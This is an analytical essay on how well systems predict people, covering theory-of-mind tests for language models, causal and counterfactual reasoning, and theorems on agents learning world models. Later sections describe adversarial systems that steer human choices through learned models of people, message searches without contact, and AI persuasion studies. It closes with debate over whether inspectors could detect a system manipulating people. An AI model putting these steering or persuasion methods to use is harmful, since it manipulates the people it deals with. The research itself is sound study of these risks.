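The learner gets the last row wrong because it has not gone through A since the paths changed, so its stored record for A is out of date. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, describe this method as a compromise between planning from scratch and relying on stored values. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites their experiments in reporting that people also have trouble when the paths change.

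A predictor of people can have the same gap. Suppose the clinic's system has learned that patients who phone usually get a Saturday appointment. If a patient starts a job that leaves only Saturdays free, the system can correctly predict that he will phone. If the clinic then gives Saturday appointments only to people who book online, the system may still predict that patients who know about the new rule will phone. The correct first prediction is evidence that the system represents aims separately, but it gives little evidence of how the system represents circumstances.

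If people are slow to adjust to changed paths, a system that replans perfectly will predict their behavior badly. Testers therefore need to compare the system's predictions with what people did, not only with the best choice.

### Language models and altered stories

Theory-of-mind tests for language models require the same kind of combination in words. In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that the best models did about as well on false-belief stories as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then made small changes to the stories, and the model he tested began to fail. In one type of story, a character finds a bag with a misleading label and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see what was inside, but the model still answered as if the label had fooled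 her.

This may be a failure to understand transparency rather than belief. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed such stories a little at a time and found that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. In Baker and colleagues' formula, the weak factor was Pr(P | S), what a person perceives in a given situation.

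Later models do better. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because newer models may have been trained on the originals. Versions of GPT-5, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek that reason before answering passed most of them, but almost every model still failed on two of the seven kinds of alteration. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and someone moves it to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest and called this a classic false-belief task. But the top of a chest is in plain view, so Adu would presumably notice that the flower had gone. The researchers think models fail on both kinds because they don't picture the scene, which would again be a problem with perception. They used only two stories for each alteration, so the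 pattern needs confirming.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a different weakness in small open models. On one set of stories, Llama-3.1-8B identified what a character knew or believed 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behavior correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so the model was apparently using a wrong rule, perhaps predicting what someone who knew all the facts would do. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its prediction score to 63.2%. The model could therefore identify the character's belief but often failed to combine it with the rest of the story.

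The strongest evidence that models combine beliefs, aims and circumstances comes from a game in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026). The model reads a description of people who enter and leave a room and move objects between containers. It is then told that one player will have to name what is in a certain container, and that a right answer earns that player's team a point. The model can give up half a point to tell someone something or to ask, or it can pass at no loss. It should tell the truth to a teammate who has a false belief, but not to an opponent who has the same belief. A model that learned separate responses to the belief and to the person's team, and added them up, could easily go wrong.

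Ackerman tested 28 models. When they had to answer without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The newest matched a small group of human players at judging what others knew and whose side they were on, although no model could reliably tell when it lacked information itself. With written reasoning, the best models were almost perfect on every task.

Ackerman also tested two ways of making the scenarios harder. Models that answered without reasoning became less accurate when the scenarios had more changes in what a character knew or believed, even though the number of events stayed the same. Adding irrelevant events had little consistent effect on these models. These results are hard to explain if the models were reacting only to the length or general appearance of the text, and suggest that they were keeping track of beliefs.

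### Holding the wording fixed

The main objection to all these tests is that the combination may be in the language rather than in any representation of a mind. A sentence such as "Ben thinks the appointment is on Thursday" already joins a person, a belief and a day, so a model might continue the story correctly because it has learned which words tend to follow such sentences.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used stories that control for much of this. One character puts an object somewhere, and another moves it. The main difference between versions is whether the first character is present for the move. Every version mentions both locations twice, and the researchers balanced which came first and which came last, so a model can't succeed just by naming the location mentioned most often or most recently. The last sentence stops before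 the location, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave the two possible endings.

Of 41 open models, 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best model scored 74.5% and people about 83%. Larger models did better, but the character's knowledge of the move affected people's answers more than any model's. Both people and models were also more likely to attribute a false belief when the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". This effect was about as large in people as in the models, so patterns in language could account for it, though they could not fully account for people's sensitivity to what John had seen.

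These were mostly small models completing sentences, and newer ones would probably score higher. But both the verb and the character's knowledge affected the answers in the study, so one accuracy figure is not enough. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) also found that "thinks" had a strong effect. It followed one model through training and found that the model learned to track the situation before it learned to track false beliefs.

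The clinic could vary the wording even less by putting two patients in the same story. Ana and Ben both want treatment, and each gets a letter moving their appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, but only Ana opens it. The system then predicts which day each patient will come. If the clinic swaps their names throughout the story, the predictions should swap too, although the story contains exactly the same words. To test aims, the clinic can write a story in which both patients read the letter but only one wants treatment.

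A system could still pass by learning a narrow rule about letters, so the test should also vary how the clinic's patients learn of the change. One might get a phone call, and another might overhear a receptionist. The test could also leave the belief unstated and let the system infer it from what a patient does, as with the student and the food trucks. If the system combines the belief with the patient's aims equally well in each case, its success does not depend on one familiar wording.

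Researchers have also looked for separate beliefs inside models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two models with about seven billion parameters each. Using simple formulas called probes, they could read both what the main character believed and what was true from the models' internal activity. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that a belief about another person's belief reuses the same internal slot as a simple belief. One would expect such reuse from a system with recombinable parts, though a probe can find information that the model never uses.

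A system that recombines its parts perfectly still may not be modeling a mind, and the same is true of a system with a single intervening variable. For example, an engineer's model might predict when a boiler will heat a house from the thermostat's reading, its setting and whether a pipe is blocked. That model would also pass a test on withheld combinations of these factors.

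## Predicting what a person would have done otherwise

Counterfactual accuracy concerns what one person would have done on a past occasion if the circumstances had been different. For example, a patient who stayed at home after the clinic's plain reminder might have come if she had received the £160 text. Knowing which text works better on average isn't enough to determine whether she would have come.

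### Three levels of causal question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels:

| Level | Activity | Question for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | How often do patients come if staff have phoned them? |
| Intervention | Doing | How often would patients come if staff phoned everyone? |
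| Counterfactual | Imagining | Would this patient, who got no call and stayed away, have come if staff had phoned? |

In Pearl's notation, these are P(*y* | *x*), P(*y* | do(*x*)) and P(*yₓ* | *x*′, *y*′). The "do" means that someone sets *x* from outside instead of observing it. The last expression is the probability that *y* would have happened under *x*, given that *x*′ and *y*′ actually happened.

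Suppose staff phone only the patients they expect to miss their appointments. Of those, 70% come, compared with 90% of the others. A call therefore predicts lower attendance, but it may not reduce attendance, since perhaps only 60% of the phoned patients would have come without one. Pearl argues that no amount of passive observation can answer questions about interventions without further assumptions. Experiments can answer those questions, but not counterfactual ones, because nobody can rerun an experiment on the same people and treat them differently.

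The clinic's bandit is already on the second level. It chooses texts by random draws that don't depend on the patient, so B's 45% estimates the share of patients who would come if the clinic sent everyone B. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives multi-armed bandits as its machine-learning example for this level. A system that keeps two counts per text can therefore answer simple questions about interventions, as long as it has tried those texts.

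The effects of new interventions are harder to predict, but GPT-4 predicted the effects of messages in survey experiments whose results were not yet public. Pearl wrote in 2018 that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered. His argument applies to systems that learn only from passive observations, whereas a language model's training text includes reports of experiments and many explanations of why people did things.

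### Two worlds with the same table

Suppose texts A and B each bring in 50% of the patients who receive them. At least two kinds of population would produce these results. In one, whether a patient responds to A is independent of whether they respond to B. In the other, half the patients respond only to A and half only to B.

| Patients who would come after | Independent responses | Opposite responses |
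|---|---|---|
| Either text | 25% | 0% |
| A but not B | 25% | 50% |
| B but not A | 25% | 50% |
| Neither text | 25% | 0% |

The clinic's response table is the same in both worlds, however many patients it includes. But if a patient came after receiving text A, the chance that she would have come after text B is 50% if responses to the two texts are independent and 0% if they are opposite. If the clinic could send each patient whichever text would bring them in, if either would, 75% of patients would come in the independent world and 100% in the opposite one.

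Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much an experiment can establish about such questions. If *a* and *b* are the attendance rates after the two texts, the share of patients who would come after A but not B lies between

max(0, *a* − *b*) and min(*a*, 1 − *b*)

Here the range is 0% to 50%. The figure is 50% in the opposite world, and 0% if half the patients come whatever the clinic sends and the other half never do. Tian and Pearl showed that no analysis of the same trial data alone can narrow this range.

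The same reasoning applies to the patient who stayed at home. In the hospital trial, 11.1% of patients missed their appointments after the plain text and 8.4% after the £160 text. Leaving chance variation aside, at least 2.7% of all patients would miss after the plain text but come after the £160 text, which is 24% of those who would miss after the plain text. The share could be as high as 100%, if 8.4% of all patients would come after the plain text but miss after the £160 text. If the manager knows nothing else about the patient, the chance that the patient would have come after the £160 text is therefore between 24% and 100%.

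Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, call this quantity the persuasion rate and place it on the third level. It is exactly 24% if the £160 text never puts anyone off, an assumption called monotonicity. The assumption is plausible for a reminder, but some patients may resent being told what they cost, and the trial can't rule this out.

A system that models how patients respond can give a definite answer, using a procedure of Pearl's that Wu and Wang describe. Suppose the model assigns each patient a number for their readiness to attend that day, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Patients who get the plain text stay away if their number is below 11.1, and those who get the £160 text stay away if it is below 8.4.

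1. Infer what the facts imply about the patient. She stayed away after the plain text, so her readiness was below 11.1.
2. Change the text to the £160 one and keep her readiness the same.
3. Predict the result. She comes if her readiness is at least 8.4, which has a probability of 2.7/11.1, or 24%.

But another model might assume that a patient's readiness for one text is unrelated to their readiness for any other. It would fit the trial just as well, and its answer would be 92%. A predictor's counterfactual answers can therefore be precise and still come entirely from its assumptions.

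### Data that could separate the worlds

Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, used measured characteristics to derive narrower limits. Suppose half the clinic's patients are over 60, and 80% of them come after A but only 20% after B, and these percentages are reversed for younger patients. At most 20% of each age group can respond to both texts, and 50% of all patients come after A. So if a patient came after A, the chance that she would have come after B is at most 20/50, or 40%, which rules out the independent world.

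The clinic could also let some patients choose their text. Tian and Pearl found that combining an experiment with data on what people choose for themselves can narrow the limits more than either alone. If 90% of the patients who choose their own text come, at least 90% must respond to at least one of the two texts. That again rules out the independent world, where the figure is 75%. This assumes that choosing a text doesn't itself make people more likely to come.

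Another option is to send the same patients A before one appointment and B before another. If each patient always responds the same way to a given text, a quarter of patients will come both times in the independent world and nobody will in the opposite one. But if attendance depends partly on the day, the results don't show what a patient would have done on the same day with the other text. The first text may also affect how the patient reacts to the second.

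None of these methods directly shows what a particular patient would have done after a different text, because each patient receives only one text for each appointment. Wu and Wang add that this question has a definite answer only if we treat each person's response to each text as fixed. If attendance is partly a matter of chance, there may be a probability that the patient would have come but no fact about whether she would have.

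Counterfactual accuracy differs from transfer as a criterion because testers can't hold out the right answers, but they can test its consequences for groups. Suppose a system recommends a text for each patient, and the clinic randomly assigns patients to get either the recommended text or a random one. If 90% of the first group come, the recommendations must capture something about who responds to which text. In the independent world, even a perfect system could not get more than 75% to come.

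### When people adjust to the policy

The result of even a good experiment may not hold once a change becomes permanent. Suppose a clinic has always sent a second reminder only for urgent appointments, and patients have learned this. The clinic then tries second reminders for a few routine appointments, chosen at random, and attendance rises sharply because these patients think their appointments are urgent. If the clinic starts sending two reminders to everyone, patients will gradually learn that the second one doesn't signal urgency, and the effect may disappear.

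In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticized the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, is that regularities in people's behavior depend partly on the policy in force when the data were collected, so they may shift when the policy changes. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high, but a government that deliberately raised inflation could not count on creating jobs, because workers and firms would come to expect higher prices and change their wage demands and plans.

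Pearl's example of doubling a price is similar. Unless market conditions are exactly the same, past sales are a poor guide because customers may react differently than they did to earlier price rises.

Economists responded by trying to model things that stay the same when policy changes, such as what people want and how they form expectations. For the clinic, this would mean modeling what patients think a second reminder means. Such a model could predict both the early success and the later decline, whereas a response table would show the decline only after it happened. This is a practical reason to include beliefs in a model of behavior, although a rule that repeated signals lose their effect could also handle this case.

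### Changing one detail in a prompt

Researchers usually simulate an experiment with a language model by changing one detail in a prompt and comparing the answers. Gui and Toubia (2023) found in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that this may change more than the researcher intends.

In one study, researchers set the price of each of 40 supermarket products at 11 levels, from zero to twice the usual price. They asked GPT-4o mini to imagine a shopper seeing the product at that price and to fill in what the shopper had paid last time. The higher the current price, the higher the past price the model filled in. Its estimates of a rival product's price and of the number of days before the product expired rose too. In a real experiment, a randomly chosen price couldn't change what a shopper had paid last time.

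The simulated purchases were also unrealistic. Gui and Toubia surveyed about 1,000 Americans, who were less willing to buy as prices rose. The model's simulated shoppers instead bought most at middling prices, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, which is probably rare in the model's training text.

They attribute the problem to an ambiguous prompt. "The product is currently priced at $6" could describe a price that an experimenter has set or one that a shopper happens to find. In the second case, it is reasonable to infer from a high price that the store's other prices are high too. The model may therefore be giving a good answer to a question about association when the researcher wanted to know about an intervention.

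The clinic could run into the same problem. If it asks a model how a patient would respond to the £160 text, the model may infer that the patient has missed appointments before, since that would explain why the clinic mentioned the cost. Its predictions for the two texts would then differ partly because it had assumed different patients.

Gui and Toubia tried to solve this problem by specifying more of the circumstances. Adding demographic details helped, but not enough. When they also fixed the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coke whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often ignore the rival's price, but mentioning it in the prompt made it decisive. In another test, the predictions improved as the researchers added the first few personal characteristics, then got worse as they added more.

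A better remedy was to describe the experiment to the model. Gui and Toubia told it that the price had been drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know this. Errors fell for every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. However, the new prompt also asked the model to act as an expert predicting a customer's answer, while the old one asked it to be the customer, so some of the improvement may have come from this change of role.

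They also trained GPT-4o mini on the survey responses for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual share of people who would buy, so lower is better.

| Training | Tested without a description of the experiment | Tested with one |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey data, experiment not described | 0.134 | 0.128 |
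| Survey data, experiment described | 0.130 | 0.113 |

Training on real responses made much more difference than describing the experiment. But the description became important when Gui and Toubia added irrelevant records of Amazon purchases to the training data. The error then rose from 0.134 to 0.233 when the description was left out of both training and testing, but only from 0.113 to 0.120 when it was included in both. Models trained on a mix of experiments and ordinary records apparently benefit from information about which is which.

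These results show that a tester who changes one word in a prompt can't assume that everything else about the simulated person has stayed the same, though language models may still be able to hold a person constant. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls the performance of such simulated experiments in realistic settings an important open question.

### Predicting how someone would change their mind

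Researchers can partly get around the missing counterfactual by asking people what they would have done otherwise. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can predict a particular person's current beliefs and how that person would respond to new information.

More than 120 people took part, and the researchers kept 54 after quality checks. Participants first filled in questionnaires about universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules about what people may build where). They rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. They then imagined a change, such as rents falling by 15% after the city allowed taller buildings, and gave new ratings. A chatbot also interviewed them about their reasoning, with 8 to 20 questions and answers per interview.

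The benchmark has 1,742 items. In 356 of them, a model reads answers from the interview and predicts a current belief, such as whether more reliable technology would make the person more or less favorable to cameras. In the other 1,386, it predicts the ratings after an imagined change. A predicted rating counts as correct if it is within one point on the five-point scale or two on the ten-point scale.

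The researchers measured the test-retest ceiling after 14 days, with only 13 people.

| | Current beliefs | Beliefs after an imagined change |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 52% | 43% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 66% | 58% |
| Best language model | 78% | 69% |
| The same people two weeks later | 85% | 86% |

The best model at predicting current beliefs closed 62% of the gap between guessing the most common answer and the human ceiling. For updated beliefs, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, closed only 38%. Several models barely beat guessing the most common answer on updates, although their mistakes were much smaller on average. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

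Models often failed to predict whether someone would change their mind at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about this 49% of the time, but its score for the direction of change was 89%. Li, Mo and colleagues conclude that the models predict no change too often. Their main comparison doesn't include a rule that repeats each person's original rating. Such a rule might do quite well, given how much error the scoring allows, and including it would show how much the models had learned about change.

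The most revealing results come from giving GPT-4o the wrong interview:

| Information given to GPT-4o | Current beliefs | Beliefs after an imagined change |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own interview on the same topic | 75% | 63% |
| The person's own interview on another topic | 59% | 45% |
| Another person's interview on the same topic | 54% | 39% |
| Demographic details only | 58% | 40% |

GPT-4o did worse on updates than random guessing when it was given another person's interview, so it was clearly using the interview. But the right person's interview on a different topic helped very little. If GPT-4o had inferred how someone reasons in general, for example that she cares more about fairness than cost, some of this should have carried over from healthcare to zoning.

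Li, Mo and colleagues infer that the model matches statements within a topic and doesn't build a consistent picture of the person. That is a reasonable explanation, but people may not be very consistent across topics. Someone's reasons for opposing cameras may contain little information about whether cheaper rents would make her accept taller buildings. The experiment would be more conclusive if human judges had made the same predictions from the same interviews. If they had done much better than GPT-4o, that would show that the model missed information in the interviews.

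The updates are also answers to hypothetical questions rather than observed reactions. A patient who says that the £160 text would have persuaded her may be wrong about herself. HugAgent therefore measures how well models predict what people say they would think, which is easier to check than what they would have done.

### What good performance under change requires

So far, the evidence that a system has learned about causes has come from particular tests. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved more generally, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, that any system that performs well under enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model.

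The agent observes some facts, makes a decision and receives a score. Making a prediction counts as a decision, so the result covers predictors of people. A causal model here is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, plus the probability of each effect given its causes. As with a bandit, the agent's regret is how far its expected score falls below the best possible one.

The theorem is that if the agent's regret stays below a small amount δ under a large enough set of changes, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. For small δ, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ. If the agent always decides perfectly, the reconstructed model is exact.

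A simplified example shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. Suppose the clinic's system must decide whether to keep a patient's slot or give it away. Keeping it scores 1 point if the patient comes and 0 otherwise, while giving it away always scores 0.5. A perfect system keeps the slot whenever the patient is more than 50% likely to come.

To find out what the system has learned about bus strikes, a tester describes a lottery that causes a strike with probability *q* and otherwise guarantees that the patient will come. If *s* is the chance that the patient comes during a strike, the total chance of attendance is *qs* + (1 − *q*). The tester raises *q* until the system switches from keeping the slot to giving it away. If this happens at *q* = 0.625, then 0.625*s* + 0.375 = 0.5, so *s* = 0.2. The tester can infer from these choices, without asking for a probability, that the system treats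 a strike as cutting the chance of attendance to 20%.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must do well under all "local" interventions on the environment, including on things it can't observe, and under random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value.
- The agent knows which change has occurred, but can't retrain afterwards.
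- The variables must include all common causes of the others.
- Some changes to the environment must change the best decision.
- The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score.
- The result holds for almost all environments, but not for finely balanced ones in which a cause has no effect on the expected score.

Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop the condition that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to agents whose decisions do affect it. The hardest condition to meet is good performance under every local intervention, and none of the human predictors described so far has met anything close to it. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that performs well under fewer interventions to have learned some of the causal relations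 but not all of them.

The theorem also guarantees knowledge only of interventions, the second level of Pearl's hierarchy. If the only variables are which text the clinic sends and whether the patient comes, every intervention has the same effect in the independent and opposite worlds. A system could therefore perform perfectly in both without being able to determine which one it was in.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for multi-step goals in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent can reliably achieve long enough sequences of goals, its behavior contains an accurate model of how its actions change the environment. An agent that completes sequences of up to 51 goals, at no less than 90% of the best possible success rate, must encode the probability of a 50% event to within about 11 percentage points. They also proved that even a perfect agent need not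 have such a model if it optimizes only the immediate result of each action. This fits the clinic's bandit, which is designed only to get the next patient to come and works with a table.

### Whether the causes must be mental

Beliefs and desires are among the causes of what people do, but certain conditions have to hold for the theorem to support the claim that a good enough predictor of people must represent these causes.

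Suppose a text reminds a patient of his appointment, and remembering makes him more likely to come. The causal chain is text → memory → attendance. If the clinic cares only about attendance, and only the text changes, it can leave memory out of its model. The shorter model, text → attendance, contains nothing mental but still correctly predicts what happens when the clinic changes the text.

Memory is harder to leave out when it is one of Whiten's intervening variables, with several causes and several effects. If the score also depends on whether the patient cancels in time and brings the right papers, memory is a common cause of all three, and a diagram without it no longer meets the theorem's condition about common causes. The model must also include memory if the tests change it by means other than the text.

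The more behaviors and changes a test includes, the stronger the reason to expect the system to represent something that plays the role of a mental state. If a tester varies only the wording of texts and measures only attendance, there is little reason to expect this.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the system has a separate internal part for memory. Richens and Everitt reconstruct the causal model from the system's decisions, and the system may store the information differently. An enormous table with the best decision for every possible change would also satisfy the theorem, so Block's objection still applies in principle.

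A causal model may also contain the right variable without identifying it as mental. A neuroscientist could describe the same cause of attendance as a pattern of activity in the patient's brain. A functionalist would still call this pattern a memory, but the diagram would not label it as one. The diagram also would not show which variables are goals and which are sources of error, since many pairs of goals and decision procedures fit the same behavior.

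In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how well an observer can infer an AI agent's beliefs from its behavior, and how reliably those beliefs predict what it will do in new situations. Assuming that a model of the world guides the agent's behavior, they derived limits on what an observer can predict from behavioral data alone. A predictor that has only seen people's behavior faces a similar problem. It may need to represent their beliefs to predict their actions well in new situations, but their past behavior may not be enough to infer those beliefs.

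## What generalization changes for manipulation and for design rules

A predictor that is often wrong about people can still help someone influence them, because it only has to rank messages better than chance. Someone with only a response table can also find effective messages, but has to try them on real people to do so.

### Searching with and without contact

Clalit Health Services, Israel's largest health care organization, has run a search much like the clinic's. Berliner Senderey, Kornitzer and colleagues report in *It's how you say it* (2020) that Clalit randomly assigned one of nine reminder texts to each of 161,587 patients. Of those who got the usual text, 21.1% missed their appointment without canceling. The best text, which warned that doing so delays treatment for others who need it, cut the rate to 14.2%. Clalit adopted this text in May 2019 for more than three million appointments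 a year.

The researchers had a theory behind each text, but they say their data don't establish why the winning text worked. That text might not do best elsewhere, since a similar appeal did worst of the four texts in the second London trial. An organization that relies on a table of response statistics would have to search for the best text again for each new population.

The number of patients needed for testing also grows with the number of options. Suppose the clinic writes ten openings, ten reasons to attend and ten closing lines, which combine into 1,000 texts. Sending each text to 100 different patients requires 100,000 patients. A bandit algorithm needs fewer, but it still has to try every text. A generalizing predictor can score all 1,000 texts for each of 10,000 patients in less than three hours, at a thousandth of a second per prediction.

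| | Response table | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients contacted to compare 1,000 texts | 100,000 | 0 |
| Patients contacted if 20 groups need separate results | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| Choice for a patient at first contact | Best text for his group | Text with the highest prediction for him |
| Record of the search | Every text tried, with its results | None, unless the developers keep a log |

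The predictor still needs training data, but the clinic may already have enough old records. A more serious limit is that picking the highest of many predictions tends to select texts whose predicted rates are too high. Suppose the true attendance rates of the 1,000 texts average 40%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. If both follow bell curves, the text with the highest predicted rate will have a prediction of about 59% and a true rate of about 45%. The best text would have a true rate of about 50%. So even a predictor whose errors are larger than the differences between the texts can help the clinic get about half of the possible improvement without contacting anyone.

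A search that contacts people is also easier to notice. If one of the 1,000 texts falsely tells patients that a test has found something serious, some of them will probably complain, and the table will show how often the clinic sent it. A predictor can score the same text for every patient in the city without anyone finding out. But a record protects people only if someone examines it. The patients in the Israeli trial did not give individual consent, because Clalit's review board judged that the texts posed no harm.

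### Steering people through a model of them

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system that searches, without contacting people, for ways to influence them. They trained a small neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to steer that network toward a chosen behavior, and tested the adversary on new people.

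The researchers explain that they could not feasibly have trained the adversary on live people, because people respond slowly and training needs a great many examples. In one task, just comparing different versions of the adversary took 324,000 simulated games, while the final test used 157 people.

In that task, players repeatedly chose one of two squares and saw a smiley face if their choice earned a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over 100 rounds, but it could decide when. Players still chose the adversary's target square 70% of the time. The adversary tended to place rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to see them. There are about 6 × 10^46 ways to place the rewards, so no experiment could fill a table with one cell for each.

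In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. By choosing when the rare shape appeared, the adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials. It had no information about the individual player.

The last task was an investment game. In each of ten rounds, the player gave the adversary some money, the experimenter tripled it, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings returned a lot at first, which built trust, and then much less. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to train another adversary to make the two sides' earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap between them.

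The predictive networks had at most ten internal units, none of them designed to represent a belief or a desire. But the networks had to capture something specific to people. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary against a standard learning formula and ran it on the network trained on human choices, the adversary achieved only 58%, not much better than the 50% expected from equal choices.

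These were artificial tasks with stakes of a few cents, so they don't show that such a system could talk someone into an important decision. In the two-squares task, the adversary also did worse against people than against the network, where it reached 76%. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary may push the predictor into situations unlike its training data, where it predicts poorly. How far such a system can steer people therefore depends partly on how well its predictor generalizes to new situations.

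### How much personal information adds

A persuader can use a predictor to find messages that work on most people or to fit a message to one person. So far, fitting the message to the person seems to add little to the effect of AI persuasion.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. When the models were told only to be persuasive, the conversations moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Information about the person, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point.

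The same study gives an example of search without contact. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. In a seven-turn conversation, the person would see only seven of at least 84 candidate replies. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9. It helped the leading commercial models much less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar. The predictor was useful even though adding personal details made little difference.

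*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human experts in four experiments with 6,923 people. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, and they had a significant advantage over human persuaders in 45 of 49 subgroups. This advantage seems to come mainly from how much the models said. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI.

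One possible explanation is that a person who hears more claims is more likely to hear one that appeals to them. If so, the models partly compensated for knowing little about each person by trying many arguments on them, which is a search with contact inside a single conversation. A person's replies also contain personal information, so even a model with no profile can adapt during the conversation. The small effect of personalization therefore shows that profiles supplied in advance add little, but modeling the individual may still help.

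Other studies differ on how much personalization helps. MIT News described a study in which choosing political ads by one attribute of the audience, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the single ad expected to work best. A campaign could make such choices from a table with one cell per ad and party, so this kind of personalization doesn't need a predictor that generalizes. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which highly customized messages did no better than a single basic argument.

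Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested what happens when the profile is wrong in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*. They sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and showed them charity appeals written for their own group, for a very different group or for no particular group. Appeals written for the right group did better in one experiment, and appeals written for the wrong group did worse in the other. A system that predicts individuals badly could therefore do worse by personalizing its appeals. This matters for the Columbia twins, whose predictions correlated only weakly with people's answers.

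Better profiles might make personalized messages more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites the view that personalization needs richer psychological information, such as personality traits or moral values, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages tailored to these can outperform generic ones.

The persuasion itself may also matter less outside experiments. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is still no evidence of strong AI persuasion in the real world. But for now, a rule that only kept personal profiles away from AI systems would remove little of the persuasive power these experiments measured.

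### Banning every learned predictor of people

A rule against human models could apply to every learned predictor of people, only to those that transfer to new situations, or only to those with variables that act as mental states. These rules would cover different systems at the clinic:

| System | Learned predictor of people | Transfers to new situations | Has mental-state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
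| Table of response rates | Arguably | No | No |
| Two-term regression | Yes | Only to new mixtures of known features | No |
| Network that reads a text's wording | Yes | Yes | Hard to tell |
| Model with a variable for remembering the appointment | Yes | Probably | Yes |

A ban on every learned predictor would be close to the idea in *Thoughts on Human Models*, which raised worries about audits and manipulation. About two years after that post, Scott Garrabrant discussed the idea with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, and gave a new reason for it. Garrabrant thought that inspectors might eventually be able to tell whether a very capable system was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was trying to manipulate them or had a legitimate purpose. If he is right, inspectors could enforce a complete ban on human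 models but not a partial one.

Shah was more optimistic about inspection and more worried that systems without human models would be less useful. In an earlier comment on the post, Shah argued that developers need a lot of information to pick out the behavior they want from everything a system could do, and that a system with enough of this information already understands people well. Developers who avoided human models would therefore have to accept weaker systems while their competitors did not. Shah thought this was realistic only with strong global coordination or if one developer was far ahead. Both agreed that some scientific work can be done without human models, and Shah gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

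The ban could also make oversight worse. Judging how a system reached its results, as well as the results themselves, helps developers catch bad reasoning. But it also teaches the system what its overseers consider good reasoning, which is information about people. Shah guessed in conversation that such feedback might increase the amount of human information in a physics system tenfold. The increase would hardly matter for a sales system, because selling already requires so much information about people. If developers avoid this feedback to keep human information out, the system may learn to reason in ways they can't follow.

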